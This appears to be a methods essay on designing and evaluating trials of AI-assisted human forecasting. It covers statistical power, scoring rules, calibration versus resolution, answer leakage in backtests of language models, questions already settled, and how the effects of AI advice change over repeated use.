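Suppose 1,000 people answer ten questions about events that each have a 70% chance, and good advice moves all of them from 80% to 70%. If eight or more of the events happen, everyone's score gets worse. The chance of this is 38%, and it would be the same with a million people, because they would all be scored on the same ten outcomes. If scores do get worse, an analyst who treats the 10,000 answers as independent will conclude with near certainty that the advice was harmful.

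*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when all participants respond to the same items, adding participants typically raises power only to a maximum below 100%, which can be low if there are few items. The 2023 trial of GPT-4-Turbo had 991 participants but only six questions. Asking an AI the same question repeatedly has a similar limit because it reduces only the randomness in the AI's answers.

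No participant has to answer all 660 questions. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* warns that long lists tire people and make their responses less valid, and examines designs that give each person only some of the items. If 300 people each answered 22 questions, with the questions spread evenly, every question would get ten answers.

Researchers can also keep luck out of the scores by using events whose probabilities they control, such as draws from an urn, and measuring how far each answer is from the true probability. Such a trial shows how people use advice, but not whether an AI knows anything about elections.

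### What to report

Calibration and resolution need separate figures, because a single score can hide opposite changes in the two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a papal election with 100 candidates. One forecaster gives each candidate a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) because of better resolution. Paleka and colleagues also recommend reporting the logarithmic score, because skill at forecasting rare events has little effect on the Brier score.

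Gains are easier to interpret as a share of the avoidable error than of the total error. Moving a user 39% of the way to the right probability removes 63% of the avoidable squared error, but if the user starts at 80% for a 70% event, it reduces the total by only 3%. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) defines the room for improvement as the value of the information to a perfect reasoner. For real events, researchers can estimate this room by finding the best way they can to combine users' answers, the AI's forecast and any market price, then testing the combination on new questions. Someone may later find a better combination, so these estimates of the room will tend to be too low, and the reported share of it too high.

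*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar calculation to find how much a perfect reasoner could gain from having both the human's and the AI's recommendations instead of only the better one. If that gain is near zero, users can't be blamed for failing to beat the AI. Researchers should also be careful about blaming users for misusing advice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

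Researchers should also break down results by users' starting skill, since the same AI may help beginners and mislead experts. They need to measure that skill on separate questions. If they group people by their first answers in the trial, the lowest-scoring group will include many who were just unlucky or careless that day and would probably have improved without the AI. Ming avoided part of this problem by testing reasoning and other traits in a separate session.

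Finally, a trial should show whether the AI makes users' errors more alike. Spiro links this risk to many people privately consulting one source. The simplest check is to score the average of all users' forecasts as well as each user's own. Suppose the average individual score improves from 0.25 to 0.23 while the spread of the forecasts falls from 0.04 to 0.01. By the averaging identity, the score of the group's average forecast gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.22.

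### Leaked answers and nearly settled questions

Forecasts can take months to settle, so researchers often test AI systems on past events instead. Paleka and colleagues show that the answers can leak through search results. When they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the first nine months of that year, one result still mentioned the prize. A model's training data may also include information about events after its official cutoff. Human participants are even harder to test on past events because they may remember what happened.

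A small leak can have a large effect. If a forecast without leakage would have given 60% to an event that happened, and slight memory of the outcome moves it halfway to certainty, to 80%, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. As Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, half of the leaked information produces three quarters of the possible distortion.

Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061. The models couldn't have memorised these outcomes, but their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff. A better check is to look for a sudden change in accuracy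 at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training data can't have included the answers. Using such checks, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, so tests on past events can still be worth running.

Some questions need no forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection of past questions were about events settled early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial. A few such questions can account for most of a measured improvement. Suppose users are 85% sure of a settled falsehood in 3.8% of questions, and 85% sure of an event with a 70% chance of happening in the rest. If an AI corrects every answer completely, more than half of its average gain comes from the settled questions. To measure improvement on open events,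 researchers should exclude these questions or report them separately.

### When an average hides what happened

One question can also produce the whole result, as the Bitcoin hash rate did in the 2023 trial. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) recommends showing the effect for every item. In a study of 20 scenarios about revealing other people's secrets, the average effect was clear, but nearly half of the scenarios did not show it. Results on ten yes-or-no outcomes still depend partly on luck, even if the questions are well chosen. Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen items can be more than enough for many experiments, and that may be true when the aim is to find out why an effect occurs.

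One lucky bet can improve a forecaster's answers to many questions, and showing every question won't reveal it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who treats one result of the US presidential election as certain and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. If the guess is right, this forecaster may beat everyone who gave honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates, so that no single event affects all the results.

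The effect of an AI may also change as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this change. They divide the total effect into the effects of first use and of habit. If first use improves a score by 0.02 and growing over-reliance then lowers it by 0.015, the lasting gain is 0.005, and a one-session trial would overstate it fourfold. They also define a "skilling effect", which is how well people do after losing the AI compared with people who never had it.

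Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these by giving some participants the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. This leaves fewer people for estimating the total effect, so a small trial may do better with just the first two groups. A common design decides at random whether to offer the AI on each question, but the results can be misleading because advice on earlier questions can change how people answer later ones without the AI. Forecasters wait a long time for outcomes, so a trial lasting a few weeks may end before users have learned how far to trust the AI.
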